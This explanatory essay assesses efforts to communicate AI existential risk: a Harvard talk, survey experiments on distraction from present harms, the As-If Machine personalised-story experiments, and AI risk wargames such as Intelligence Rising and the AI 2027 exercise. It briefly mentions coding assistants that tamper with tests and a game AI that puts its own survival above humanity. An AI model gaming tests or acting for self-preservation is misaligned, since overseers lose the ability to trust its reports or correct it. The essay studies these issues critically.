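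One detail counts in favour of persuasion. Before the talk, people's familiarity with the subject made no significant difference to their estimates. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher estimates than those who knew more. If newcomers had been catching up with better-informed people, the two groups' estimates should have moved closer together. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only ten people described themselves as experts. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the talk, when people shaken by it might well have decided that they had known very little before.

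Audiences can learn more from some of Soares's examples than from others. An essay on the website Notes from the Circus criticizes guests on political podcasts for comparing people facing superintelligence to animals facing humans, because the comparison conveys helplessness without establishing which abilities would give a machine such power. The razor crabs have the same fault, since a crab already has claws and the audience never has to ask how an AI would get comparable abilities. The coding assistants are better evidence because they really do tamper with tests. Their behavior supports the claim that training can produce aims nobody intended, but the argument from that claim to extinction needs several more steps.

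Kestin could have learned more by asking people, as they left, to write down the best argument for Soares's conclusion and the best argument against it. Anyone who could do both would have learned something, whether their estimate had gone up or down.

The available claims about policy influence concern the book, not the talk. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), which advertised another event the next day, states that speakers in the US Congress and the House of Lords had cited the book. That shows some legislators knew of it, but not that it led to any legislation. Soares complained at the Science Center that people in Washington still thought the issue was jobs and the economy.

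### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that talks like this do damage even if the audience fully understands them. This criticism grew in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". An article in Prospect replied that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate, because journalists treated the people who build AI as the authorities on its dangers and paid much less attention to critics concerned about jobs, copyright or the industry's power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really advertising, since their warnings imply that the technology is powerful enough to deserve enormous investment. ITWeb also warns of regulatory capture, in which the companies become indispensable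 advisers on their own regulation.

The accusation of advertising fits a chief executive better than it fits Soares, who wants governments to restrict the hardware that AI companies need. But a listener who comes away believing that AI could outwit humanity may also conclude that it can do a company's accounting. It is doubtful that many listeners do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the AI boom: ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction.

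The claim about distraction is older. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks constant attention to the end of the world has made matters worse (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). The computer scientist Timnit Gebru told CNN that hypothetical scenarios draw attention away from algorithmic discrimination and the concentration of corporate power (reported in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*).

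If talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about discrimination or lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines and their opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that only their content would differ.

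The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction. In the second, they rated immediate harms as 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, which gives the critics some support. That result was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

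The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from this that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that reading five headlines does not make the average person care less about present harms, at least straight away. An hour with Soares, or years of alarming news, might have a different effect. More importantly, a survey respondent can rate two dangers as serious, but a parliamentary committee with time for one bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. Answering it would require records of budgets and legislative agendas. Gebru's complaint is mostly about institutions, so the experiments barely test it.

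It is also possible that most people ignore warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers suspect that a line as stark as the book's title makes people defend themselves against the thought of death. They did not observe whether anyone later signed a petition or called a politician, and a message that ranks low can still have some effect. But the respondents had not chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so they may be a better guide than the Harvard audience to how the wider public would react.

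Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, in the hope that public pressure will also lead to rules against the larger risks. The drawback for Soares is that a public mobilised over jobs may get retraining schemes, which a government could pay for without slowing the development of superintelligence.

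## Personalised stories: the As-If Machine experiments

The messages about jobs and children that did best with Trippenbach and colleagues' respondents were the same for every reader. The As-If Machine (AIM) instead helps each person write a story in which a policy risk disrupts their own work, errands and family. In October 2026, Ashkinaze and colleagues at the University of Michigan published two randomised experiments with it, one about cuts to science funding and one about cyberattacks on satellites. Neither was about AI risk, but they give much better evidence than the Harvard talk or the plays about AI that a simulated experience can make a distant risk feel close. This is because the researchers chose at random who would write a story, whereas people chose for themselves whether to attend the talk and the plays.

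### How a participant and the machine write a story

AIM is a web application that runs four language-model agents, each with its own instructions. Participants start by filling in an intake form. In the satellite experiment, they entered which state they lived in, what they relied on most in a normal day (such as a maps app or card payments), and how long their cash would last if card readers stopped working. They also entered whom they would most want to reach if phones became unreliable, and what they would want to talk about.

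Dana, an imaginary participant, says she lives in an Ohio suburb, pays for everything by card, keeps almost no cash, and would want to check that her mother had her medicine. AIM turns these answers into a short character description. The first agent writes an opening set on an ordinary day, perhaps with Dana at a supermarket till when her card stops working. A second agent forecasts how the attack would affect someone in her position. A third combines the opening and the forecast into a plot of about 100 words, but Dana sees only the opening.

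She then has seven minutes to continue the story. When she pauses in mid-sentence, the fourth agent, which has the hidden plot, suggests the next few words. She can press Tab to accept them or keep typing. If she writes "I tried to ring Mum again, but", it might suggest that the call dropped, but it should not add that she was frightened. Early testers objected to suggestions that described their feelings, so the designers instructed the agent to leave thoughts and emotions to the writer. Across the two experiments, participants accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, or 17%. The accepted text contained many nouns and physical details, while words like "worried" and "panic" came mostly from the participants.

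The researchers settled the main events in advance. In the satellite script, attackers break into a ground station and knock out the timing signals that banks and power grids depend on. Payments fail, and later the shops run out of food. The story must end with the disruption continuing, without a rescue or a hopeful turn at any point. In the science-funding script, the participant rings to see a specialist about the health problem that worries them most and learns that the wait is 14 months because the hospital has lost a federal grant for training specialists. Their symptoms get worse while they wait.

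Much of this comes from research on narrative transportation, which recommends familiar material, physical detail and a clear chain of cause and effect. AIM also avoids stating a policy argument, on the theory that people argue back less when they draw the conclusion themselves. But it comes fairly close to stating one when a hospital scheduler explains that the delay is due to a grant cut.

### The results

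The satellite experiment (894 participants) and the science-funding experiment (1,007) each had three groups: AIM, a ready-made story, and unrelated writing. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The science story followed a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. The satellite story was a scenario from a NATO workshop about how an attack would affect everyday life.

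The table gives AIM's effects in standard deviations. Each percentage is the chance that a random AIM participant scores higher than a random member of the comparison group, so 50% would mean no effect. The percentages are rough conversions from the standard deviations and assume that answers follow a bell curve.

| Experiment | Outcome | Against the ready-made story | Against unrelated writing |
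|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Closeness | 0.36 SD (60%) | 0.80 SD (71%) |
| Science funding | Attitudes | 0.16 SD (55%) | 0.10 SD (53%), not significant |
| Satellites | Closeness | 0.38 SD (61%) | 0.90 SD (74%) |
| Satellites | Attitudes | 0.54 SD (65%) | 0.67 SD (68%) |

One of the closeness questions was whether people could see how an attack would affect their daily lives. On a nine-point scale, AIM participants averaged 7.9, readers of the NATO scenario 7.0, and people who had written about something unrelated 6.0. Most of the gain came from fewer AIM participants feeling that the issue had very little to do with them.

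Attitudes to satellite security changed a good deal. AIM participants rated its personal importance at 83 out of 100, compared with 72 among readers of the NATO scenario, and were more willing to oppose a politician who wanted to cut its funding. Attitudes to science funding barely changed, and even the 0.16 SD difference slightly overstates AIM's effect, because it comes from a comparison with readers of the cancer story. That story was meant to increase support, but its readers ended up marginally less supportive than people who had written about something unrelated.

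The first experiment's comparison on closeness was also biased towards AIM. The AIM group had just spent six minutes imagining the effects of funding cuts, while the other group had read about a cure. Both groups then reported in the questionnaire how easily they could imagine the effects of cuts. The satellite experiment was fairer because both groups had a cyberattack to think about. AIM's advantage there was almost the same, which makes the result on closeness fairly convincing.

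It is less clear which part of AIM produced the effect, because Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the personal details, the scenario and the act of writing together. Another group could have read a finished story about their own week without writing any of it. If they had felt as close to the risk as the writers did, the six or seven minutes of typing would be unnecessary.

Participants answered all these questions straight after the task and nobody contacted them again, so there is no way to know whether AIM's effects lasted longer than the anxiety viewers felt after *The Day After*, which had largely gone within three days. The researchers also recorded only what people said they would do, not what they did.

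### Why closeness and attitudes came apart

AIM made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, so closeness alone can't explain why attitudes moved so much more in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues think many people had already made up their minds about science funding. In an archive of about eight million American news stories from the previous two years, 493 contained the phrase "science funding" and only 17 mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. Among people who had not used AIM, political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding, but 0.7% for satellite cybersecurity. When participants commented on the exercise, 13.7% in the science funding experiment indicated that they already had a view or knew about the issue, compared with 6.5% in the satellite experiment.

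The results by familiarity fit the same pattern. In the science experiment, people who had rated their knowledge of the subject at one or two out of seven became 0.32 SD more supportive than readers of the cancer story with equally low ratings. Those who knew more did not shift. In the satellite experiment, the less familiar group shifted by 0.68 SD and the more familiar group by 0.47 SD compared with the NATO scenario, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. People new to the subject had also changed their minds most at the Harvard talk.

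People who know little about satellites also have more to discover. About a third of the substantive positive comments in the second experiment described noticing a dependence or a weakness for the first time, and some participants realised that never carrying cash was a bad idea. This is partly ordinary learning. Someone who learns that card payments need satellite timing has a good reason to care about satellite security, whether or not the story felt close.

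The questions may also explain some of the difference. The first experiment measured attitudes with only two. One was about how much American science had benefited people over the past decade, and a story about a future appointment gives people little reason to change their answer to that. The other was about what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, and the answers had a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points. Imprecise questions make any effect look smaller. The researchers used seven better questions for satellites, so the two attitude effects are not directly comparable.

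They checked several other explanations, including the improved interface and differences between the samples, and found little support for them. Poor measurement doesn't easily explain the result for ideology either, because it should have weakened that link too. Settled opinions probably contributed, but only an experiment that used the same questions for both topics could show how much.

By contrast, the satellite question on "personal importance" is so similar to "relevant to my life" that some of the attitude effect may be an effect on closeness. But answers about spending and voting also shifted, by 0.51 and 0.41 SD compared with the NATO scenario, so the overlap can't explain the whole effect.

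### Did closeness change people's minds?

Ashkinaze and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through an intermediate step, closeness. In the satellite experiment, closeness appeared to account for 0.24 SD of the 0.54 SD difference from the NATO scenario.

This doesn't prove that closeness was the cause. The experiment randomly assigned who used AIM, but not how close each person felt afterwards. Someone who already worried about hackers would probably report both more closeness and more support for spending, which would look like an effect of closeness in the analysis. The influence could also run the other way, since people who have just decided that satellites matter may then describe them as relevant to their lives. The researchers say their results are consistent with an effect through closeness but don't establish one.

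The science-funding figures show how odd the results of such an analysis can be. Compared with unrelated writing, AIM's total effect on attitudes was 0.10 SD, yet the estimated effect through closeness was 0.33 SD. For the sum to work, AIM must also have lowered support by 0.23 SD in some other way:

0.33 − 0.23 = 0.10

Perhaps it did, since about 13% of the substantive criticisms in that experiment came from people so involved in their own predicament that they lost sight of funding as a policy. But it is just as possible that 0.33 is too high because closeness and support share causes that nobody measured. Such a cause would have to be fairly strong to reduce the estimate to zero (the researchers put the necessary correlation at about 0.4), but a much weaker one could still inflate it.

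The researchers had designed AIM around narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. In the two experiments combined, however, absorption contributed almost nothing to the change in attitudes once the analysis accounted for how close the issue felt. The cancer story in the first experiment moved its readers more than AIM participants' own stories moved them (4.6 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but it left the issue feeling further away. Playwrights could take this as a warning that an audience may weep for a character and still think of the danger as that character's problem.

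### Earlier attempts to bring a risk closer

*Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 experiments with 57,855 participants from climate research, where results have been mixed. Trying to make climate change feel closer had a negligible average effect on climate action (a correlation of 0.03, or roughly 0.06 SD). In studies that only measured how close climate change felt, people who felt it was closer tended to act more (a correlation of −0.24 between distance and action).

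One reason may be that climate change has little psychological distance left to remove. Opinion polls show that most people already see it as happening now and nearby (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023, *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*). Few people think about satellites at all, and few see them in that way.

AIM also changes several dimensions of distance at once. Dana's attack happens today, in her suburb, to her and her mother, and the story presents it as fact. This may have helped, since Langlais and colleagues found larger effects in experiments that changed more than one dimension. But many climate studies measure more than an opinion given minutes after a writing exercise, and AIM might do worse on those measures.

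The closest comparable experiment had discouraging results. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a stranger in 2050, or one seemingly from their own child in 2050. The parents supplied the child's name, age and location and chose a picture. Every version described one future in which people had acted on climate change and one in which they had not.

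Both letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050. Neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, and the child's letter did no better than the stranger's. AIM had changed its participants' sense of distance, but the letters hardly changed parents' sense of it. That could be because parents only read the letters, whereas AIM's participants had to work out for themselves what they would do next.

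One weakness of the parents' study is that its main analysis covers only the 1,654 people who opened both futures. Of these, 659 had the report, 515 the stranger's letter and 480 the child's. People seem to have been more likely to skip part of a letter than part of the report, so the three groups may no longer have been quite alike.

The study gives another reason to distrust mediation analysis. The letters did not raise support for climate policies, even though they raised empathy and parents who felt more empathy supported those policies more.

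A more modest kind of personalisation did change what people did. Nobel and Hiscox (2025), in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, worked with an Australian bank that emailed 12,985 homeowners about protecting their property from wildfires. Naming the customer's suburb doubled the share who clicked through for advice, but only from 0.48% (31 people) to 0.96% (62 people). The fire season was a few weeks away, and these homeowners could prepare by clearing their gutters. Someone who has just written about losing a job to AI has no such obvious next step, which was also the problem with *The Day After*.

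### The same tool for any risk

AIM cannot check whether a risk deserves attention. A researcher can change the subject by editing a plain-text file, and the demonstration that comes with the paper is about a morning when gravity stops working. The code is free to download, so a campaign group could use it to make people feel how a real gap in hospital AI rules might hurt them. A company could use it to make people feel how the same rules might delay their treatment, and someone else could use it to present an invented threat.

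The experiments did not include a false risk, so nobody has measured how well AIM would promote one. But implausibility was not a major obstacle to changing attitudes. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the substantive criticisms were that the story wasn't believable, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday". Attitudes still changed more in that experiment than in the science experiment, where fewer people made this complaint.

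*Simulation does not just inform choice, it changes choice* (2023) argues that picturing one possible future also makes it seem more plausible relative to the others. In a related result from Powdthavee and colleagues, the letters made parents think the good future less likely than readers of the report did, although the report described the same two futures. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not ask how probable a satellite attack was. Their experiment may have led some participants to overestimate the danger, and participants had no figure for its probability to correct this.

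Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that AIM is less open to abuse than AI text that people only read, because participants write the story and can refuse every suggestion. They also told participants the general scenario in advance. They admit that someone else could leave out that warning, and that whoever runs the system controls the scenario and how hard the agents steer.

Their own data weaken the first part of this defence. The amount of AI text people accepted was unrelated to how close the risk felt or to their attitudes afterwards, and their sense of control over the story had little relation to either. People who disliked AI also felt closer to the risk. These are only correlations, but they suggest that rejecting the AI's suggestions offers little protection. The persuasion may come mostly from the opening and the premise, which participants cannot refuse.

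The form also raises a privacy problem. For the science story, participants disclosed their greatest health concern, how strained their finances were and how they spent a typical Friday afternoon. A university's ethics board reviewed the project, but a political campaign that collected the same answers would learn what each voter fears.

There are fairer ways to use such a tool. The story could come with an estimate of how likely the event is and a note on who disagrees. People could also write a second story, set in a week when the proposed policy is in force and they bear its costs. Dana might write about the satellite attack and then about the local service that lost its budget to pay for better security. This would bring AIM closer to a deliberative format and might shift her opinion less.

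Before these experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues planned to keep the agents realistic by giving them documents to draw on. That should work reasonably well for satellites, since engineers know which services need the timing signals. It would also work for some AI risks, such as voice-cloning fraud, where a story could follow the cases of real victims. But some experts think humans are likely to lose control of AI and others think this is far-fetched, so whoever picked the documents on that risk would largely decide how the story went. Extinction would also be hard to portray through personal stories, because soon nobody would be left to tell them.

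## Role-playing games: Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercise

Role-playing games give people more influence over the ending than The As-If Machine, whose participants can write what they like but cannot stop the satellite attack. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and technology companies through a decade or more of AI development, and their choices help decide whether it goes well. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had the idea after taking part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI during a 2017 visit to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, that role-play "did not end well".

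Intelligence Rising began as a loose role-play in which an expert made up the consequences of whatever the players did. The designers later added rules, partly so that people with less expertise could run it. The game now has five versions, including a board game and one for large groups. A charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen them since 2022.

### One round of Intelligence Rising

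A briefing for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, describes a version with four teams: the United States, China, Google's parent company Alphabet, and the Chinese technology company Tencent. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, as well as a supply of AI researchers. In every round a team takes two actions, at least one in public, and assigns its researchers to new technologies or products. Teams can bargain with one another before they act. A round takes about half an hour and represents two years, and a session lasts around four hours.

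An early round might go like this. Alphabet's researchers finish a general language model and turn it into a writing product, which adds a point to the company's budget. The model can also produce automated propaganda, which is worth a point of soft power. Alphabet announces the product and keeps quiet about the propaganda. The American team privately offers Alphabet government contracts in return for first use of it. China publicly proposes an AI safety treaty and, as its secret second action, tries to steal the model. Tencent spends its budget hiring researchers.

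The facilitator then rolls six-sided dice for each action, and every five or six counts as a success. If one success is enough, an action works 33% of the time with one die, 56% with two and 70% with three. Suppose the theft succeeds but the Americans find out. The facilitator describes the scandal and lowers global stability, a score that all the teams share. In the next round, the American team has to decide whether to negotiate a treaty with the country that stole from an American company.

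A team can win by keeping one of its powers three points ahead of the next highest for a full turn or by safely developing a transformative technology such as artificial general intelligence. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops such a technology without sufficient safety measures.

The course of a game depends heavily on the facilitator's judgement. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a game in Paris for 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The facilitator told the players off and said that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. That is plausible, but a chip ban might also leave China too weak to risk a war. The players had no way to check, and had to continue the game on the facilitator's assumption.

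### What facilitators saw in 43 games

In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Races between the teams made the world of the game less stable. The interests of companies and their governments were hard to reconcile. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could completely change the course of AI development.

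CSER says that successive groups of doctoral students in AI have played the game and that leading AI laboratories have used it. A typical session has four to 12 players, so 43 sessions would have involved roughly 170 to 520 people.

The study draws on the experience of the people who ran the games. Unlike any single player, they had watched many groups face the same decisions, but they had also decided the outcomes. A facilitator who believes that races are destabilising will tend to rule that a race has lowered global stability, and after 43 games the belief will look well supported. The designers also kept changing the rules, so a pattern may have appeared in only one version of the game.

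The finding on agreements is more informative, because no rule forces teams to make or break treaties. But a player who cheats on a treaty faces no consequences after the session ends, whereas a real government does. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are careful to describe their findings as patterns in a simulated environment. They also say they believe the game succeeds in teaching people about AI governance, but the study does not measure this.

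CSER says that participants fill in surveys before and after the game, and that publications based on these and other observations would appear "shortly". In their 2025 article, Gruetzemacher and colleagues still called the evaluation of participants forthcoming. It does not seem to have appeared since, so after more than four years of games, the public has the facilitators' impressions but no figures on whether players changed their minds.

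### The AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems get good enough at AI research to speed up the development of their successors, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, one of them disastrous for humanity. The group also turned the scenario into a tabletop exercise in which players try to reach an ending of their own.

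The basic version of the AI 2027 exercise starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that is better at programming than any human and China has stolen a copy. Players take roles such as the US president, the Chinese government, the head of the leading AI company, or the AI safety community, and one person plays the AI. In *Intelligence Rising* the teams' research decisions affect which technologies arrive and when, but in this exercise AI improves at the pace set out in the scenario. Players can therefore practise responding to very fast progress without learning whether it will happen.

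Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, played the AI in a game with about a dozen people. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable every round. Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values, since its developers could not be sure of them. The roll went badly for humanity, because the AI, though not evil, would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity if it had to pick one.

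Adler came away with a better idea of how the situation looks from the AI's side, and called the essay about it *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Adler already thought that developers could not reliably control an AI's values, so the exercise did not convert a sceptic. Adler also pointed out an unavoidable flaw in the exercise, which is that a person has to think of the plans for an AI that is supposed to become smarter than any person. A facilitator can compensate by letting those plans succeed more often, though nobody knows how much help would be realistic.

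Another player took part in two of these exercises, and the results depended heavily on the starting assumptions. In the first, the US government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expected it to be in reality. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the country that was worried and competent, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and fewer friends to bargain with. It could not even get Brazil to support its proposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States.

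This comparison is a useful argument about who has the leverage to bring about a pause, but it is weak evidence about what China could really achieve, because each kind of game was played only once, the players were different, and the second game started only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively. The player also doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game, where everyone important soon had an AI adviser and the AIs exploited every human quarrel.

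One reader of this account objected that the game had too few AIs, and expected that in reality there would be thousands or millions of systems with separate goals. An organiser replied that the game did include many AIs, but that the five largest factions controlled around 90% of the computing power and money. Whether players accept that assumption will affect the picture of the future they leave with, and the game cannot show whether it is right.

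A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* had a more basic complaint. The commenter had played the AI Futures Project's exercise and *The Endgame*, a game by D. Scott Phoenix that about 40 people tested in Berkeley. In both, the commenter wanted an accurate response to players' creative strategies but got whatever ruling the facilitator had time to improvise. The commenter learned about as much from *The Endgame*, which lasted 90 minutes, as from the AI Futures Project's exercise, which lasted more than six hours.

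*The Endgame* also had problems, according to the game designer who wrote the article. Only imagination and the facilitator's patience limited what a team could do in a turn. Some players weren't sure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or criminals misusing AI. Three people played the entire public, and they spent two rounds complaining before trying to overthrow the US government.

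### Who has played

Other groups have adapted both games. In September 2025, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran a version of the AI 2027 exercise in Warsaw for 19 leaders of the animal movement. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a game of four rounds over three hours. In the starting scenario, China is exporting an AI system for raising caged chickens cheaply. Campaigners organised mass protests against it in Africa, but shoppers preferred the low prices. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until the company's AI could replace them.

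Several participants rethought their strategy as a result. One said that in the game, ordinary campaigning had no time to work, and concluded that the movement had little time left to influence the future. Another said, "The game made me sad." These comments suggest that the danger felt real to at least some players. However, Sentient Futures published only a selection of paraphrased answers from its feedback form. It also recruited people who already cared about both animals and the future.

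Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, made a game for a retreat and used an AI model as the game's facilitator. It has no dice, so that strategy, not luck, decides the outcome. *AGI development role playing game* is a do-it-yourself version of *Intelligence Rising* by someone who had played with effective altruism groups in the Netherlands. It is for eight to 20 people who already have a basic understanding of AI and its risks. At least one public meetup in Europe has offered the AI 2027 exercise, in ten-minute rounds that each cover a month. RAND runs exercises for officials and, according to *"Day After" AGI Games*, has held hundreds of them.

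The players have mostly been AI researchers, students, policy specialists and activists, but the AI Futures Project hopes to reach a wider public. In 2025 it advertised for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* and said it hoped that millions of people would eventually play. Language models would control the other characters, so the game would not need a facilitator. There is no sign that an online game has reached anything like that audience. A small group that met in India the same year put a free single-player prototype online, but it is about misinformation during an election.

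The need for a facilitator is the main obstacle to reaching a large audience. If one person can run a four-hour game for 12 people, reaching a million would take more than 83,000 sessions. An AI facilitator solves this problem, but then a language model's output determines how dangerous AI is in the game, and its rulings are even harder to check than an expert's.

### World Climate: a game with measured effects

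The best evidence on what such games can do comes from climate change. In *World Climate*, players act as delegates to United Nations negotiations. They pledge cuts to their countries' emissions, and the facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a computer model that calculates how much the planet will warm. The first set of pledges is usually too small, so the delegates negotiate again.

In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (2018), Juliette Rooney-Varga, John Sterman and colleagues analysed surveys from more than 2,000 participants at 39 sessions in eight countries. After playing, people knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and more hope, and were keener to learn and to act. According to the University of Massachusetts Lowell, where Rooney-Varga works, 81% became more motivated to combat climate change. Americans who opposed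 government regulation of markets, who are more likely to doubt climate change, gained as much as others did.

The combination of urgency and hope is encouraging. Players of *World Climate* see a catastrophe coming and then try to negotiate a way to avoid it, whereas viewers of *The Day After* saw one they could do nothing about. Gains in knowledge were not linked to willingness to act, but players whose sense of urgency rose also tended to become more willing to act. That is only a correlation, and enthusiastic players may have given higher answers to both questions.

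The study had no control group. Students may want to seem inspired by a session their teacher organised, and people can improve on a knowledge test simply because they have seen the questions before. The surveys did not track what participants did later, so it is unknown how many acted on their intentions.

A fairer test would give half the classes the game and the other half a good lecture with the same facts, then question everyone again after three months. Without the lecture group, nobody can tell whether people benefited from playing a delegate or just from spending an afternoon on the subject.

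Even if these results are sound, games about AI may not do as well, because no model like C-ROADS exists for AI. C-ROADS is based on physics and decades of measurements, and its builders checked it against larger climate models, so players learn something about the real climate when it calculates that a set of pledges leads to 3°C of warming. In a game about AI, a facilitator's ruling that the AI has deceived its makers reflects what the facilitator thinks would happen.

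### The objection that vivid stories feel too likely

A detailed game can make a future seem more probable because each added detail makes the story easier to picture, even though adding details can't make the story more likely. Formally, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because A happens in every case where A and B both happen. Judging the combination to be more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

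Take a simplified story like those in the AI games, with invented probabilities:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds an AI that out-programs any human by the date in the story | 60% | 60% |
| China steals a copy | 60% | 36% |
| Neither government slows down | 70% | 25% |
| The AI has goals its makers did not intend | 60% | 15% |
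| People lose control of it | 50% | 8% |

Each step has at least a 50% chance of happening, so the story feels plausible throughout, but the chance that all of it happens is about 8%. If the later steps don't depend on the theft, leaving it out raises that chance to about 13% but makes the game duller.

Experts make this mistake too. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although its event was a special case of the first group's. The invasion provided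 a reason for the break, much as a facilitator provides reasons for events in a game.

Merely imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Gerald Ford had won and others that Jimmy Carter had. Each group then thought its imagined winner had a better chance. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, some residents of an Arizona city heard about the benefits of cable television, while others were asked to imagine enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. Someone who plays the US president in an AI crisis for an afternoon spends much longer imagining events than the people in either study did.

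The effect can reverse when an event is hard to picture. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Compared with students who hadn't imagined anything, those who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

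This result is the best argument for the games. Many people may dismiss the possibility of losing control over AI partly because they can't picture it, and a game could correct that error. But nothing in a game limits the correction, so players who started with too low an estimate of the risk could easily finish with one that is too high.

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against learning from stories long before people worried about AI risk had role-playing games of their own. In the 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that people discuss AI as if *Terminator* and *The Matrix* were past cases to learn from. Storytellers choose events that make a good story, and they have to settle on one outcome, whereas a forecaster can say that an ambush has a 30% chance of happening. Readers who know that a story is invented may still start from it when they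 think about the future, and adjust too little.

A game with dice is a little better than a novel in this respect. The AI may turn out friendly in one session and hostile in the next, so people who play several times see a range of outcomes. But the designer still decides the range and how likely each outcome is. For example, the designer who reviewed *The Endgame* proposed making an AI almost unstoppable once it reached the highest levels, because an even contest would be boring and unrealistic. Players would then keep losing to advanced AI because of that rule.

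The designers reply that they are teaching people about choices, not forecasting. The briefing for *Intelligence Rising* calls it a sandbox, and Sentient Futures states that its results are not a prediction. On this view, players learn how a chip ban looks from Beijing, or how quickly a treaty fails if nobody can verify compliance, and these lessons are useful even if the scenario never happens.

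Some evidence supports a stronger defence. Kesten Green compared three ways of predicting the decisions in six real conflicts, which participants read about in disguised form (*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, 2002). People who relied on their own judgement got 28% right, and specialists in game theory got 37%. When students acted out the conflicts, 64% of their decisions matched the real ones. Role-play therefore seems good at showing how people with opposing interests will respond to one another. But Green's participants had an accurate description of the situation and a short list of options, whereas in a game about AI the situation is the most uncertain part.

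The reply also conflicts with one of the designers' aims. CSER's first stated purpose for *Intelligence Rising* is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". That is a reasonable goal if players' initial estimates are too low, but it is still an attempt to change what they think will happen, so the designers can't defend the game by saying that it only teaches about choices.

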